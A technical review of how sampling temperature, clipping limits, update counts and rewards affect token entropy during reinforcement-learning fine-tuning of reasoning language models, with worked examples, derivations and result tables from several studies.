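Uncertainty also depends on how far a response has progressed. Yang and colleagues plotted entropy by position for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found that it fell as responses went on. They suggest that each new token narrows what can sensibly follow.

The paper derives the decline from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, but the theorem doesn't imply a decline. More context can't raise the expected entropy of the same next token, but the eleventh token is a different variable from the tenth, so its entropy can be higher. For example, a policy that always writes "The answer is" and then picks a digit uniformly at random has zero entropy for the first three words and 2.3 nats at the fourth. In his later dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) calls the theorem a motivation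 and "not a strict derivation".

The dissertation also describes a test of whether the model's own text causes the narrowing. Replacing the beginning of a response with random tokens made the effective number of next tokens jump, but the number fell again as the model continued writing. The decline therefore seems to depend on the text the model has written, not only on position in the response.

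Deng and colleagues found a U-shaped curve instead, with high entropy at the beginning and end of responses. Near the end, entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither curve is a general rule. An average at a late position can also be misleading because it includes only responses long enough to reach that position.

To find out where a choice matters most, Deng and colleagues replaced high-entropy tokens with the most probable alternative and generated several continuations from both versions. Replacing early tokens changed the accuracy of the final answers considerably, while replacing late ones had little effect. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that continuations that branched off early gave better majority-vote accuracy than those that branched off late.

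The points in a response where random choices are useful may not be the best points for stronger updates. Deng and colleagues tried increasing the size of the advantage for either early or late tokens. Emphasizing late tokens gave higher accuracy and longer responses, which averaged 1,146 tokens compared with 904 when early tokens were emphasized.

### Annealed decoding

Yang and colleagues turned the advantage of early branching into a sampling method, exploratory annealed decoding. The temperature starts high and falls with each token:

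Tₜ = max(1 + T_max − exp(t / d), T_min)

Here t is the token's position and d sets how slowly the temperature falls. T_max was 1.2, and T_min was 0.1 for the models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For the 7B model the team raised T_min to 0.8, because very low temperatures could lead it to plausible but wrong solutions. The first few tokens, which often follow a template, keep a temperature of 1.

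Because responses get longer during training, d increases by 5 with every training step, from 25 up to a maximum of 40,000. The schedule for the smaller models changes greatly as a result:

| Training step | d | Temperature falls below 1 after | Temperature reaches 0.1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 tokens | 19 tokens |
| 100 | 525 | 96 tokens | 390 tokens |
| 1,000 | 5,025 | 916 tokens | 3,728 tokens |

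At the start of training, the policy therefore generates almost the whole response at a temperature of 0.1. The early exploration the method is named after becomes substantial only after some training. When Yang kept d at 25 throughout training, performance dropped abruptly.

Models trained on mathematics problems with the schedule solved more problems within 16 attempts than models trained at fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The lead narrowed when each prompt had 16 training responses instead of 4 or 8. On a stricter measure based on the worst of 16 attempts, the gains lasted only with a correction for the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the policy being trained. The schedule also made majority votes among responses from unmodified Qwen2.5 models more accurate for most numbers of responses.

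Yang later trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the *DAPO* problems, with d starting at 500, and again got better results on AIME 2024 than with ordinary temperature sampling. He also tried a schedule in which the temperature rises, which did worse than a fixed temperature. However, with limits of 0.1 and 1.2, his formula for the rising schedule starts at 1.1 and soon reaches 1.2. If he used those limits, he mostly tested a constant high temperature, and a schedule that starts at a low temperature remains untested.

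### What to log beside the mean

Suppose 80% of steps have an entropy of 0.02 nats and 20% have 1.2. The mean is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.256 nats, a value that no step has or even comes close to. The uncertain fifth accounts for 94% of it. Very different distributions can have the same mean:

| Entropy of the steps | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Share above 0.672 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0% |
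| 60% at 0.02, 40% at 0.61 | 0.256 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0% |
| 80% at 0.02, 20% at 1.2 | 0.256 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 90% at 0.02, 10% at 2.38 | 0.256 | 0.02 | 2.38 | 10% |

The median separates only the first row from the others, so a log should also include high percentiles, such as the 80th and 95th. Wang and colleagues tracked percentiles throughout training. If the 95th percentile falls while the median stays near zero, the policy is becoming more certain at the few steps where it still had several plausible tokens. A fall in the mean alone could also come from longer responses with more routine text.

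The share of steps above an entropy threshold is easier to interpret, provided the threshold is fixed. If the threshold is reset to each batch's 80th percentile, the share is always 20%, even after entropy has collapsed. The threshold of 0.672 comes from one model at T = 1, so another project would need to choose its own, such as the base model's 80th percentile, and keep both the threshold and the temperature constant.

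Averaging percentiles from separate GPUs doesn't generally give the percentiles for all steps combined. Instead, each GPU can count how many of its steps fall into each of a few dozen entropy ranges. A program can then add up the counts across GPUs and read approximate percentiles from the total. Long responses have more weight in these percentiles, as they do in the pooled mean.

Percentiles and shares ignore the order of the steps. A 500-token response with 100 uncertain steps at the beginning has the same percentiles and shares as one with an uncertain step after every four certain ones. Only the sequence of entropies distinguishes them, and Liu and colleagues also compare these sequences in their training reward. Each step adds only one number, so a program can store the sequences with the texts for a few dozen fixed prompts. Plots of average entropy by position should also show how many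 responses reach each position.

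## Sampling temperature and average entropy during training

Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy at a single step with fixed logits. But during training, the temperature also affects which texts the policy generates, and every update changes the logits. A higher temperature can therefore lower average entropy in principle, and a run that starts with higher entropy than another can end with lower entropy.

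### Whole responses at different temperatures

Mattei and Loureiro compare two ways of applying temperature to a language model. The exact way raises the probability of each complete response to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum of these powers over all possible responses. Because this treats each complete response as a single option, the single-step theorem applies, and whole-sequence entropy never falls as T rises. But no program can go through every possible response to compute the sum, so generation programs apply the temperature at each step separately, which is called myopic temperature scaling.

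When temperature is applied at each step, raising T makes unlikely first tokens more common. If these tokens lead to less varied continuations than the likely ones, the policy samples varied continuations less often. This loss of entropy can outweigh the entropy gained at the first step.

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the policy picks the second token uniformly from 1,000 options. After B, it always picks the same token.

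| T | Probability of A | First-step entropy | Expected second-step entropy | Whole-sequence entropy | Sequence-level mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 6.217 | 6.54 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.562 | 5.181 | 5.74 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 0.634 | 0.657 | 4.379 | 5.04 | 2.52 |

As T rises, entropy increases at the first step, stays at ln 1,000 (6.908 nats) at the step after A, and stays at zero at the step after B. Average entropy falls only because the policy samples B more often.

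The exact method would have the opposite effect, because each of the 1,000 responses that start with A has a probability of 0.0009, compared with 0.1 for the single response that starts with B. At T = 2, it would cut B's share from 10% to 1% and raise whole-sequence entropy to 6.89 nats, whereas step-by-step scaling increases B's share to 25%.

Mattei and Loureiro's own example has a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with a probability of 0.55. After a 1, the second token is almost an even choice, and after a 0 it is nearly certain. Whole-sequence entropy falls from 1.097 to 1.083 nats between about T = 0.3 and T = 0.7, and rises with T outside that range. (The paper also gives the first probability as 0.51, and the effect occurs with that value too.)

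These examples prove that the decline is possible, but Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real models. Real models give every token a nonzero probability, so at a high enough temperature every step approaches a uniform choice and average entropy must rise. Measured averages also tend to rise with temperature in the ordinary range. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLVR had an output entropy of 0.22 on AMC 2023 problems at T = 0.6 and 0.47 at T = 0.9. One likely reason is that sampling an improbable token often leads to unfamiliar text, where later steps also have high entropy.

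### Three training temperatures in AceReason-Nemotron 1.1

How entropy changes after the first update is harder to predict. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model for mathematics and programming by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on responses from DeepSeek-R1 and then applying GRPO with one update per batch. They compared three sampling temperatures during one stage of training, which used mathematics problems and a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. They plotted what they call temperature-adjusted entropy, the entropy after dividing the logits by the training temperature.

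| Training temperature | Starting entropy | Later course | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | rises to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | falls to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

The run at T = 1.0 started with the highest entropy but ended well below the run at T = 0.85, which started in the middle. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewards explain the difference. Early in training, average rewards were 3 to 4% lower at T = 1.0 than at 0.85, which may have pushed the policy towards responses that already had high probability. At 0.85, random choices reduced accuracy less, so training would have suppressed them less. This remains a conjecture because the experiment didn't vary rewards separately from temperature.

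Training at each of the three temperatures improved on the fine-tuned model, which scored 62.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on AIME 2025. The evidence that 0.85 is better than 1.0 is weaker than the evidence that either is better than 0.6. On AIME 2024, 0.85 scored 2.3 points higher than 1.0, and the standard deviation of a score is about 0.7 points with 64 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, the two scored practically the same. The table also has only one trained model per temperature, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

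From several trials, Liu and colleagues derived the rule of thumb that the training temperature should keep temperature-adjusted entropy around 0.3. But a fixed temperature determines only where entropy starts. In the run at temperature 1.0, entropy fell from 0.4 to 0.22. A team that follows the rule therefore has to monitor entropy and may have to change the temperature during training.

### Comparing temperature-adjusted entropies

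Before the first update, all three runs had the same weights, so their starting entropies show how random the training responses were at each temperature, not a difference between policies.

Later entropy values support some conclusions about the weights, because raising T never lowers the entropy at a fixed step. The run at T = 0.85 ended with an entropy of 0.38, so its final policy would have an entropy of at least 0.38 at T = 1.0 on the same texts. The run at T = 1.0 ended at 0.22. At T = 1.0, the policy trained at 0.85 was therefore less certain on its own texts than the policy trained at 1.0 was on its own.

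The same reasoning fails for the run at 0.6. The starting model had an entropy of 0.15 at T = 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1.0. The run's entropy stayed below 0.2, but if the trained model responded to temperature in a similar way, its entropy at T = 1.0 would be well above 0.22, the final value of the run at 1.0. The run at 0.6, which had the least random training responses, may therefore have produced a less sharply concentrated policy than the run at 1.0, which had the most random responses at the start.

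Researchers can also use temperature to match the entropies of two models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares the base version of Qwen2.5-7B at T = 0.6 with its RLVR-trained version at a higher temperature. The higher temperature was chosen separately for each benchmark to give both models about the same output entropy, and was 0.9 for AMC 2023. This removes the difference in average entropy, but the two models can still be uncertain at different steps and in different texts.

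### Why raising the temperature doesn't stop collapse

Low training temperatures also caused problems for Skywork-OR1, another open reasoning model. An early 32-billion-parameter version learned more slowly when trained at T = 0.6 than at T = 1.0, with both models tested on AIME 2025 at T = 0.6. An adaptive entropy bonus kept average entropy near 0.2 in both runs, so a collapse to zero can't explain the gap. The developers observed that entropy at low temperatures either started extremely low or fell to near zero within about 100 training steps. At T = 1.0, entropy started higher and the early learning signal was stronger, but entropy still eventually declined.

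A higher temperature can't guarantee lasting randomness because training can cancel its effect. When a program divides the logits by T for both sampling and training, the policy can restore any earlier distribution by scaling up its logits. In the four-token example with logits 4, 3, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 1.2 increases the entropy from 0.773 to 0.882 nats. If training then multiplies every logit by 1.2 while T stays at 1.2, the entropy returns to 0.773. If training multiplies them by 2.4 instead, the entropy falls to 0.383.

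Temperature has a more direct effect if the program samples at T but trains the policy at T = 1. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* gives a theorem for this case, with a formal proof in earlier work on the AEPO method. The theorem covers REINFORCE updates with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so only correct responses contribute to the update. Sampling these responses at a temperature above 1 raises the policy's entropy relative to sampling at T = 1, and a temperature below 1 lowers it.

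The effect is easiest to see at one step where every token earns the same reward. The drawn token's logit has a gradient of 1 − p and every other logit one of −p, with p taken at T = 1. Averaged over draws at temperature T, a token's logit changes in proportion to

p(T) − p(1)

With T = 1, the expected change is zero. In the four-token example with T = 1.5, the change is −0.114 for A, +0.043 for B, +0.044 for C and +0.028 for D. A, the most likely token, falls relative to the other three, and entropy rises. With T = 0.6, the changes are +0.139, −0.098, −0.029 and −0.012, and entropy falls. In effect, the update moves the policy towards the distribution that produced the samples.

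A negative advantage reverses these signs, so wrong responses sampled at a high temperature make the policy sharper. In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero. If a token were equally common in right and wrong responses, the flattening from right responses and the sharpening from wrong ones would cancel, leaving only the effect of reward differences between tokens. This helps explain why a higher temperature does so little to preserve entropy in an ordinary GRPO run.

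### Right and wrong responses in SCOPE-RL

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, tested the two kinds of response separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the *DAPO* problems with batches of 4,096 responses. Changing the temperature for all responses altered the entropy curve only slightly, and entropy fell steadily at both high and low temperatures. They then kept the ordinary batch and added 64 extra responses per update:

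| Extra responses | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| Correct, high temperature | sustained rise |
| Wrong, high temperature | faster fall than with GRPO alone |
| Correct, low temperature | more severe collapse |
| Wrong, low temperature | rise, with a rapid collapse in reward |

All four directions match the calculation for a single step. The last case also shows that preventing a fall in entropy isn't enough. In a related test, the team added only wrong responses, and average entropy rose from 0.49 at step 50 to 7.2 at step 250, equivalent to a uniform choice among more than a thousand tokens at each position.

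The paper's theorem covers a simplified policy that makes a single choice and learns only from correct answers. If entropy falls during an update at T = 1, a slightly higher sampling temperature makes it fall less. When there is one correct option, this happens because reinforcing that option lowers entropy only if the policy already favours it, and a higher temperature makes the policy sample a favoured option less often. The theorem holds only near T = 1 and while entropy is falling. It also assumes that an update for one option doesn't change the logits of the others, which isn't true of language models.

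SCOPE-RL turns the result into a control method. It adds a few correct responses at a temperature that depends on the gap between current entropy H and a target H₀:

T = 1 + H₀ − H, limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2

With a target of 0.5, an entropy of 0.35 gives a temperature of 1.15, and an entropy of 0.6 gives 0.9. The extra responses make up less than 2% of the batch. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 54.8%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. When Wang and colleagues sampled the extra correct responses at a constant temperature of 1, entropy fell to 0.018 by step 350 and accuracy fell to 51.3%. Mixing correct and incorrect extra responses also led to collapse.

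*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* suggests that high-temperature sampling maintains entropy through the distribution used to weight tokens, rather than by finding rare, valuable responses. The paper tests the samples and weights separately. One run sampled at T = 1 but multiplied each token's contribution by p(T)/p(1), as if the text had come from the tempered distribution. In the four-token example at T = 1.5, these weights would be 0.84 for A, 1.17 for B, 2.27 for C and 3.17 for D. Entropy remained stable. Another run sampled from the tempered distribution and applied the inverse weights, and entropy collapsed even though the texts were more unusual.

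Wang and colleagues also found that entropy declined again when they corrected SCOPE-RL for the difference between sampling and training temperatures. The method works because of this mismatch, which other training programs try to remove. The mismatched samples make up only a small share of the batch, which limits the bias they introduce.

### Building the temperature into the weights

A program can train the policy to have a flatter distribution at T = 1 instead of sampling at a higher temperature. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Internalize the Temperature* after entropy had collapsed. Their program computes the policy's logits on its own responses, divides them by 1.2, and trains the policy's distribution at T = 1 to match the resulting flatter distribution over the whole vocabulary, without using rewards. Because the target is computed from the current policy, it flattens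 as the policy does, and entropy eventually rises faster and faster if this training continues. The team therefore stopped it early and returned to reinforcement learning.

They started from models whose average entropy had fallen below 0.08 nats and raised it to above 0.12. For comparison, they continued other runs from the collapsed model with the sampling temperature raised to 1.2. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks with eight responses per problem, and pass@8 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct response among the eight:

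| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base pass@8 | Qwen3-8B-Base accuracy | Qwen3-8B-Base pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| Sampling at T = 1.2 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| Flatter distribution in the weights | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Raising the sampling temperature accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, so it can be useful even though it doesn't prevent collapse. Changing the weights adds 0.6 to 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the policy that generates the text and the policy that training improves. But they used verl, which normally also divides the logits by the sampling temperature during training. If it did so here, the remaining mismatch would be between training at 1.2 and testing at 1.0.

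### Temperatures that change during training

If entropy falls while T stays constant, a program can raise T to compensate. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, adjust the temperature after every training step to keep average entropy at its initial level:

new T = T × (1 + T ln(H₀ / H) / (ln V + ln ln V))

Here H₀ is the average entropy of the first batch, H is the current average, and V is the vocabulary size. If entropy has halved at T = 1 and the vocabulary has 152,000 tokens, the new temperature is 1.048. The formula assumes that this small increase will double the entropy, but many distributions need a larger one. In AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, raising the temperature from 0.85 to 1.0 increased the starting entropy by only about 50%. But the program repeats the correction at every step, so the temperature can keep rising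 until entropy recovers.

With such a controller, the entropy curve can stay flat while the policy's entropy at T = 1 falls, and the change is visible only in the rising temperature curve.

Liao and colleagues also lower the entropy target to 90% of its initial value in the last 40% of training. Larger reductions made training unstable. Their method, combined with a scheme that generates more responses for harder problems, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.5% to 42.8%, averaged over three training runs. The average gain over four benchmarks was 1.6 points, and part of it may come from how responses were allocated.

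A single temperature for the whole batch also treats every step alike. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small network to choose the temperature at each step. It reads the model's internal state, decides whether to keep the previous temperature and, if not, draws a new one from a fixed range. The program updates this network and the language model in turn, using the same rewards for both. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks:

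| Temperature during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7 | 37.6 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9 | 38.5 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4 | 39.6 |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4 | 39.7 |
| Learned | 30.5 | 40.9 |

The network learned to set higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for calculations and final answers. Yang and colleagues' annealed schedule, which lowers the temperature as a response gets longer, did no better here than a constant temperature of 1.2. Both models did better at 1.2 than at 1.0, whereas the AceReason model did best at 0.85. The best fixed temperature evidently depends on the model and its earlier training.

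Another option is to sample responses to the same prompt at several temperatures. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, spread the responses to each prompt over temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4. This matched the fastest single-temperature run early in training and overtook it by step 95. A mixture of 1.0 and four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 did about as well as 1.0 alone, although single temperatures that high didn't train well. When the four higher temperatures were raised to around 3, accuracy was 51% instead of 56%. The responses sampled at 1.0 apparently provided enough correct answers to keep training going.

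The same team tried a higher temperature only at steps whose entropy was high compared with recent steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 23.5%, compared with 18.0% at a constant temperature of 1.0. But on AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 51.7% to 40.5%. In a second setting, performance dropped sharply after step 100 while training rewards looked normal. All these experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

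### The 0.3 rule and other models

Liu and colleagues based their rule on their own training runs, and none of the other experiments tests it directly on a different model. The closest evidence comes from SCOPE-RL, which can hold entropy near a chosen target. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues obtained these averages over seven benchmarks:

| Entropy target | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
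|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 11.3 | 74.4 |
| 0.50 | 54.8 | 36.4 | 18.9 | 75.3 |
| 0.75 | 53.5 | 33.6 | 15.1 | 77.0 |
| 1.00 | 53.1 | 33.2 | 15.6 | 74.8 |

An entropy target of 0.5 gave the highest average score, but a different target scored highest on each of the three competitions. AIME 2025 alone accounts for more than half of the difference in average score between targets of 0.25 and 0.5. The results support a moderate level of entropy over a very low or very high one, but they do not identify a precise optimum.

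They don't necessarily contradict the 0.3 rule either, because SCOPE-RL defines entropy using the policy at T = 1, while the entropy of the best AceReason run was measured at T = 0.85. Before training, the AceReason model's entropy was 0.26 at T = 0.85 and 0.4 at T = 1. If the same ratio held, an entropy of 0.3 at T = 0.85 would correspond to about 0.46 at T = 1, close to SCOPE-RL's best target. The match may be a coincidence, since the AceReason model had been extensively fine-tuned before RL and SCOPE-RL's had not.

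Other projects use different values. Skywork-OR1's developers set a lower bound of 0.2, and Liao and colleagues use each model's own starting entropy as the target. Yang and colleagues say their collapse threshold of 0.08 is specific to their setting. A team with a new model could use 0.3 to choose its first trial temperature, but would still need to compare test scores at several temperatures.

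## Why average entropy rises or falls during training

At any sampling temperature, each update changes the logits and raises or lowers average entropy, depending on which tokens the update favours. The derivative of the entropy formula gives the direction of the change for a single step.

### The gradient of entropy

Suppose an update raises the logit of one token, v, by a tiny amount. Under the softmax, pᵥ grows at the rate pᵥ(1 − pᵥ), and every other probability pⱼ shrinks at the rate pⱼpᵥ. Differentiating H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ with these rates gives

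∂H/∂zᵥ = −pᵥ (ln pᵥ + 1) + pᵥ Σⱼ pⱼ (ln pⱼ + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to one and Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ is −H. The ones cancel, which leaves

∂H/∂zᵥ = −pᵥ (ln pᵥ + H)

The sign depends on how the token's surprisal, −ln pᵥ, compares with the entropy. Raising the logit of a token that is less surprising than average lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a more surprising one increases it. The boundary is a probability of exp(−H), which is one divided by the effective number of choices. In the four-token example, where H is 0.773, the boundary is 0.46:

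| Token | Probability | ln p + H | ∂H/∂z | Estimated change in H if the logit rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.696 | 0.411 | −0.286 | −0.029 |
| B | 0.256 | −0.589 | 0.151 | +0.015 |
| C | 0.035 | −2.589 | 0.090 | +0.009 |
| D | 0.013 | −3.589 | 0.046 | +0.005 |

Recomputing the entropy exactly gives changes of −0.029, +0.014, +0.009 and +0.005, so the estimate is good for a change of this size. Only A is above the boundary, so raising the logit of even the second most likely token, B, increases entropy.

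If an update changes several logits at once, the effects add up:

ΔH ≈ −Σᵥ pᵥ (ln pᵥ + H) Δzᵥ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The sum is a covariance because the bracket is the deviation of each token's ln p from the probability-weighted average, −H. Entropy falls when an update raises the logits of likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. Adding the same number to every logit gives a covariance of zero, since the probabilities don't change.

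### What a reward does to entropy

Training doesn't adjust one logit in isolation. When the policy draws token s and the response earns an advantage A, a gradient step of size η raises the logit of s by ηA(1 − pₛ) and lowers every other logit by ηA pᵥ. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, insert these changes into the formula:

ΔH ≈ ηA × [Σᵥ pᵥ² (ln pᵥ + H) − pₛ (ln pₛ + H)]

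They call A times the bracket the entropy polarity of the update. In the example, the bracket is −0.129 if the policy drew A, +0.308 for B, +0.247 for C and +0.203 for D. With ηA = 0.1, rewarding A therefore lowers entropy by 0.013 nats, and rewarding B raises it by 0.031. A negative advantage reverses every sign, which gives the four cases that Hao and colleagues distinguish:

| Drawn token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
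|---|---|---|
| Likely | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Unlikely | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Drawing likely tokens more often can't by itself lower average entropy, although Zhang and colleagues give it as the reason entropy is easier to lose than to regain. In the example, the policy draws A, which lowers entropy, 70% of the time. It draws B, C and D less often, but they raise entropy by larger amounts, and the probability-weighted average of the four changes is exactly zero. If every token had the same advantage, entropy would stay level on average.

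Entropy falls on average when likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. Suppose responses that continue with A have an average advantage of +0.2 and all others −0.46, so that the overall average is about zero. With η = 0.1, the expected change is −0.006 nats. If the unlikely tokens did better by the same margin, it would be +0.006. *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the general form for an average advantage of zero:

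ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p × A)

Entropy usually falls when training starts from a pretrained model, because the model already favors correct answers and rewards reinforce that preference. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and found that it consistently gave correct responses a higher log-likelihood than wrong ones. According to verl's documentation, Cui and colleagues, whose 2025 study popularized the covariance formula, also found that the covariance stayed positive in their runs.

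### Where the formula fails

The derivation treats one state by itself, gives every logit its own adjustable parameter, and assumes a small step. It also keeps the texts fixed, although an update changes which texts the policy generates. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also assumes that the objective has no entropy bonus or KL penalty and that clipped tokens can be ignored.

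Tokens in a real model share parameters, so an update for one also affects others. The simple formula ignores most of these interactions. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the formula in which every pair of possible next tokens contributes according to how much their gradients overlap.

Li and colleagues avoid the free-logit assumption by working with probabilities. For any small change δp, however it arises, the change in entropy is approximately −Σ δpᵢ ln pᵢ. Making a token more likely therefore lowers entropy if its probability is above the geometric mean of the other tokens' probabilities, weighted by how much probability each of them loses. This condition is more general but less useful for prediction, because the weights are known only after the update.

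Hao and colleagues tested two estimates against measured entropy changes during GRPO training of three Qwen models. The covariance estimate of Cui and colleagues was almost unrelated to the measured changes, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08. Hao and colleagues' own estimate, which uses each step's entropy and leaves out clipped tokens, had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. They call it highly accurate, but it ranked the changes much better than it predicted their size. Its Pearson correlation was only about 0.4, so it accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

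The first estimate fails partly because it compares a token's log-probability with the average over the whole batch instead of the average at its own step. In an even choice between two tokens, rewarding either one has no first-order effect on entropy, because entropy is already at its maximum for two tokens. But if the batch average is −0.25, the rewarded token's log-probability of −0.69 is below average, so the estimate wrongly predicts that entropy will rise.

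Clipping can also change entropy in a way the covariance doesn't predict. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by a coin flip. Such rewards are unrelated to token probability, so their covariance with it is zero and entropy should stay constant. But entropy fell steadily with clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and rose without it.

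The rise without clipping comes from second-order terms, which the formula leaves out. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a policy with two options, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4% and raise it if the probability is higher. Language models are nearly certain of the next token at most steps, so a rise in their entropy is plausible.

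Even rounding can change whether average entropy rises or falls. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16 before it computes the ratio of new to old probability. A token with a probability of 1% has a log-probability of −4.6, and near that value bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.031. The rounding makes the ratio too high on average, so updates reach the upper clipping limit too early and the lower one too late. When the team removed this rounding and trained in float16, entropy rose rapidly in a *DAPO* run with Qwen3-8B where it had previously collapsed.

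### Experiments with clipping limits

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues, varies several of these influences in one setup. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in verl on the 17,000 *DAPO* problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Each batch had 256 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, sampled at T = 1 without truncation and limited to 4,096 tokens. Before training, average entropy on a sample of 1,000 training prompts was 0.366 nats.

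The clipping runs changed the limits on the probability ratio:

| Run | Lower limit | Upper limit | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.018 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.539 |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.016 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.047 |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 |

Average entropy collapsed when the upper limit was 1.20 but rose above its starting value when the limit was 1.28. Changing the lower limit had a much smaller effect.

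Both *CE-GPPO* and Hao et al. found that clipping mainly affects improbable tokens, whose ratios change most easily. Clipping at the upper limit cuts off rewards for these tokens, which would have raised entropy, and clipping at the lower limit cuts off penalties, which would have lowered it (see the four cases above).

### Clip-Higher and "clip-high"

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) and Jin and colleagues agree that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, but they use similar names for opposite changes. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park and colleagues use "clip-high" and "clip-low" for clipping at the upper and lower limits. Jin and colleagues use "Clip-Higher" for raising the upper limit and "Clip-Lower" for lowering the lower limit, both of which reduce clipping. This is why the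 title seems to contradict Jin and colleagues' results, in which Clip-Higher raised entropy and Clip-Lower reduced it.

Park and colleagues prove these directions for a simplified policy in which one token has nearly all the probability at each generation step. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of generation steps before training and at 92% after 360 training steps. The assumption matters, because random rewards left entropy roughly constant despite clipping in a randomly initialized model, whose token probabilities are almost uniform.

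The team also checked the result in a real model with AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. They made one update to Qwen2.5-3B, copied the model and the optimizer's state, and repeated the second update with different clipping settings. On the same texts, clipping at the bottom raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats, and clipping at the top lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. The larger effect at the top is consistent with the Clip-Free run having higher entropy than the default run.

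Rewards also lower entropy independently of clipping. When Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose with random rewards but fell with real ones.

### Updates per batch and training data

Jin and colleagues also split each batch into one, two or four parts and updated the model after each part. With the default limits, entropy fell further with more updates, ending at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the looser upper limit, entropy rose, and more updates made it rise faster.

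With one update per batch, clipping has no effect because the policy is still the one that generated the responses. The fall from 0.366 to 0.118 in that run must therefore have other causes, mainly the rewards. The run with four updates per batch also had four times as many updates in total, so part of its additional decline may come from more training.

Petrenko and colleagues observed a similar pattern on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps through code. The policy trained with GRPO, which made two passes over each batch, lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while the policy trained with a method that made a single update per batch lost considerably less.

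To vary the diversity of the data, Jin and colleagues drew subsets of the training problems either at random or from the largest clusters of similar problems. These runs used the default limits:

| Number of problems | Final entropy, similar problems | Final entropy, random problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
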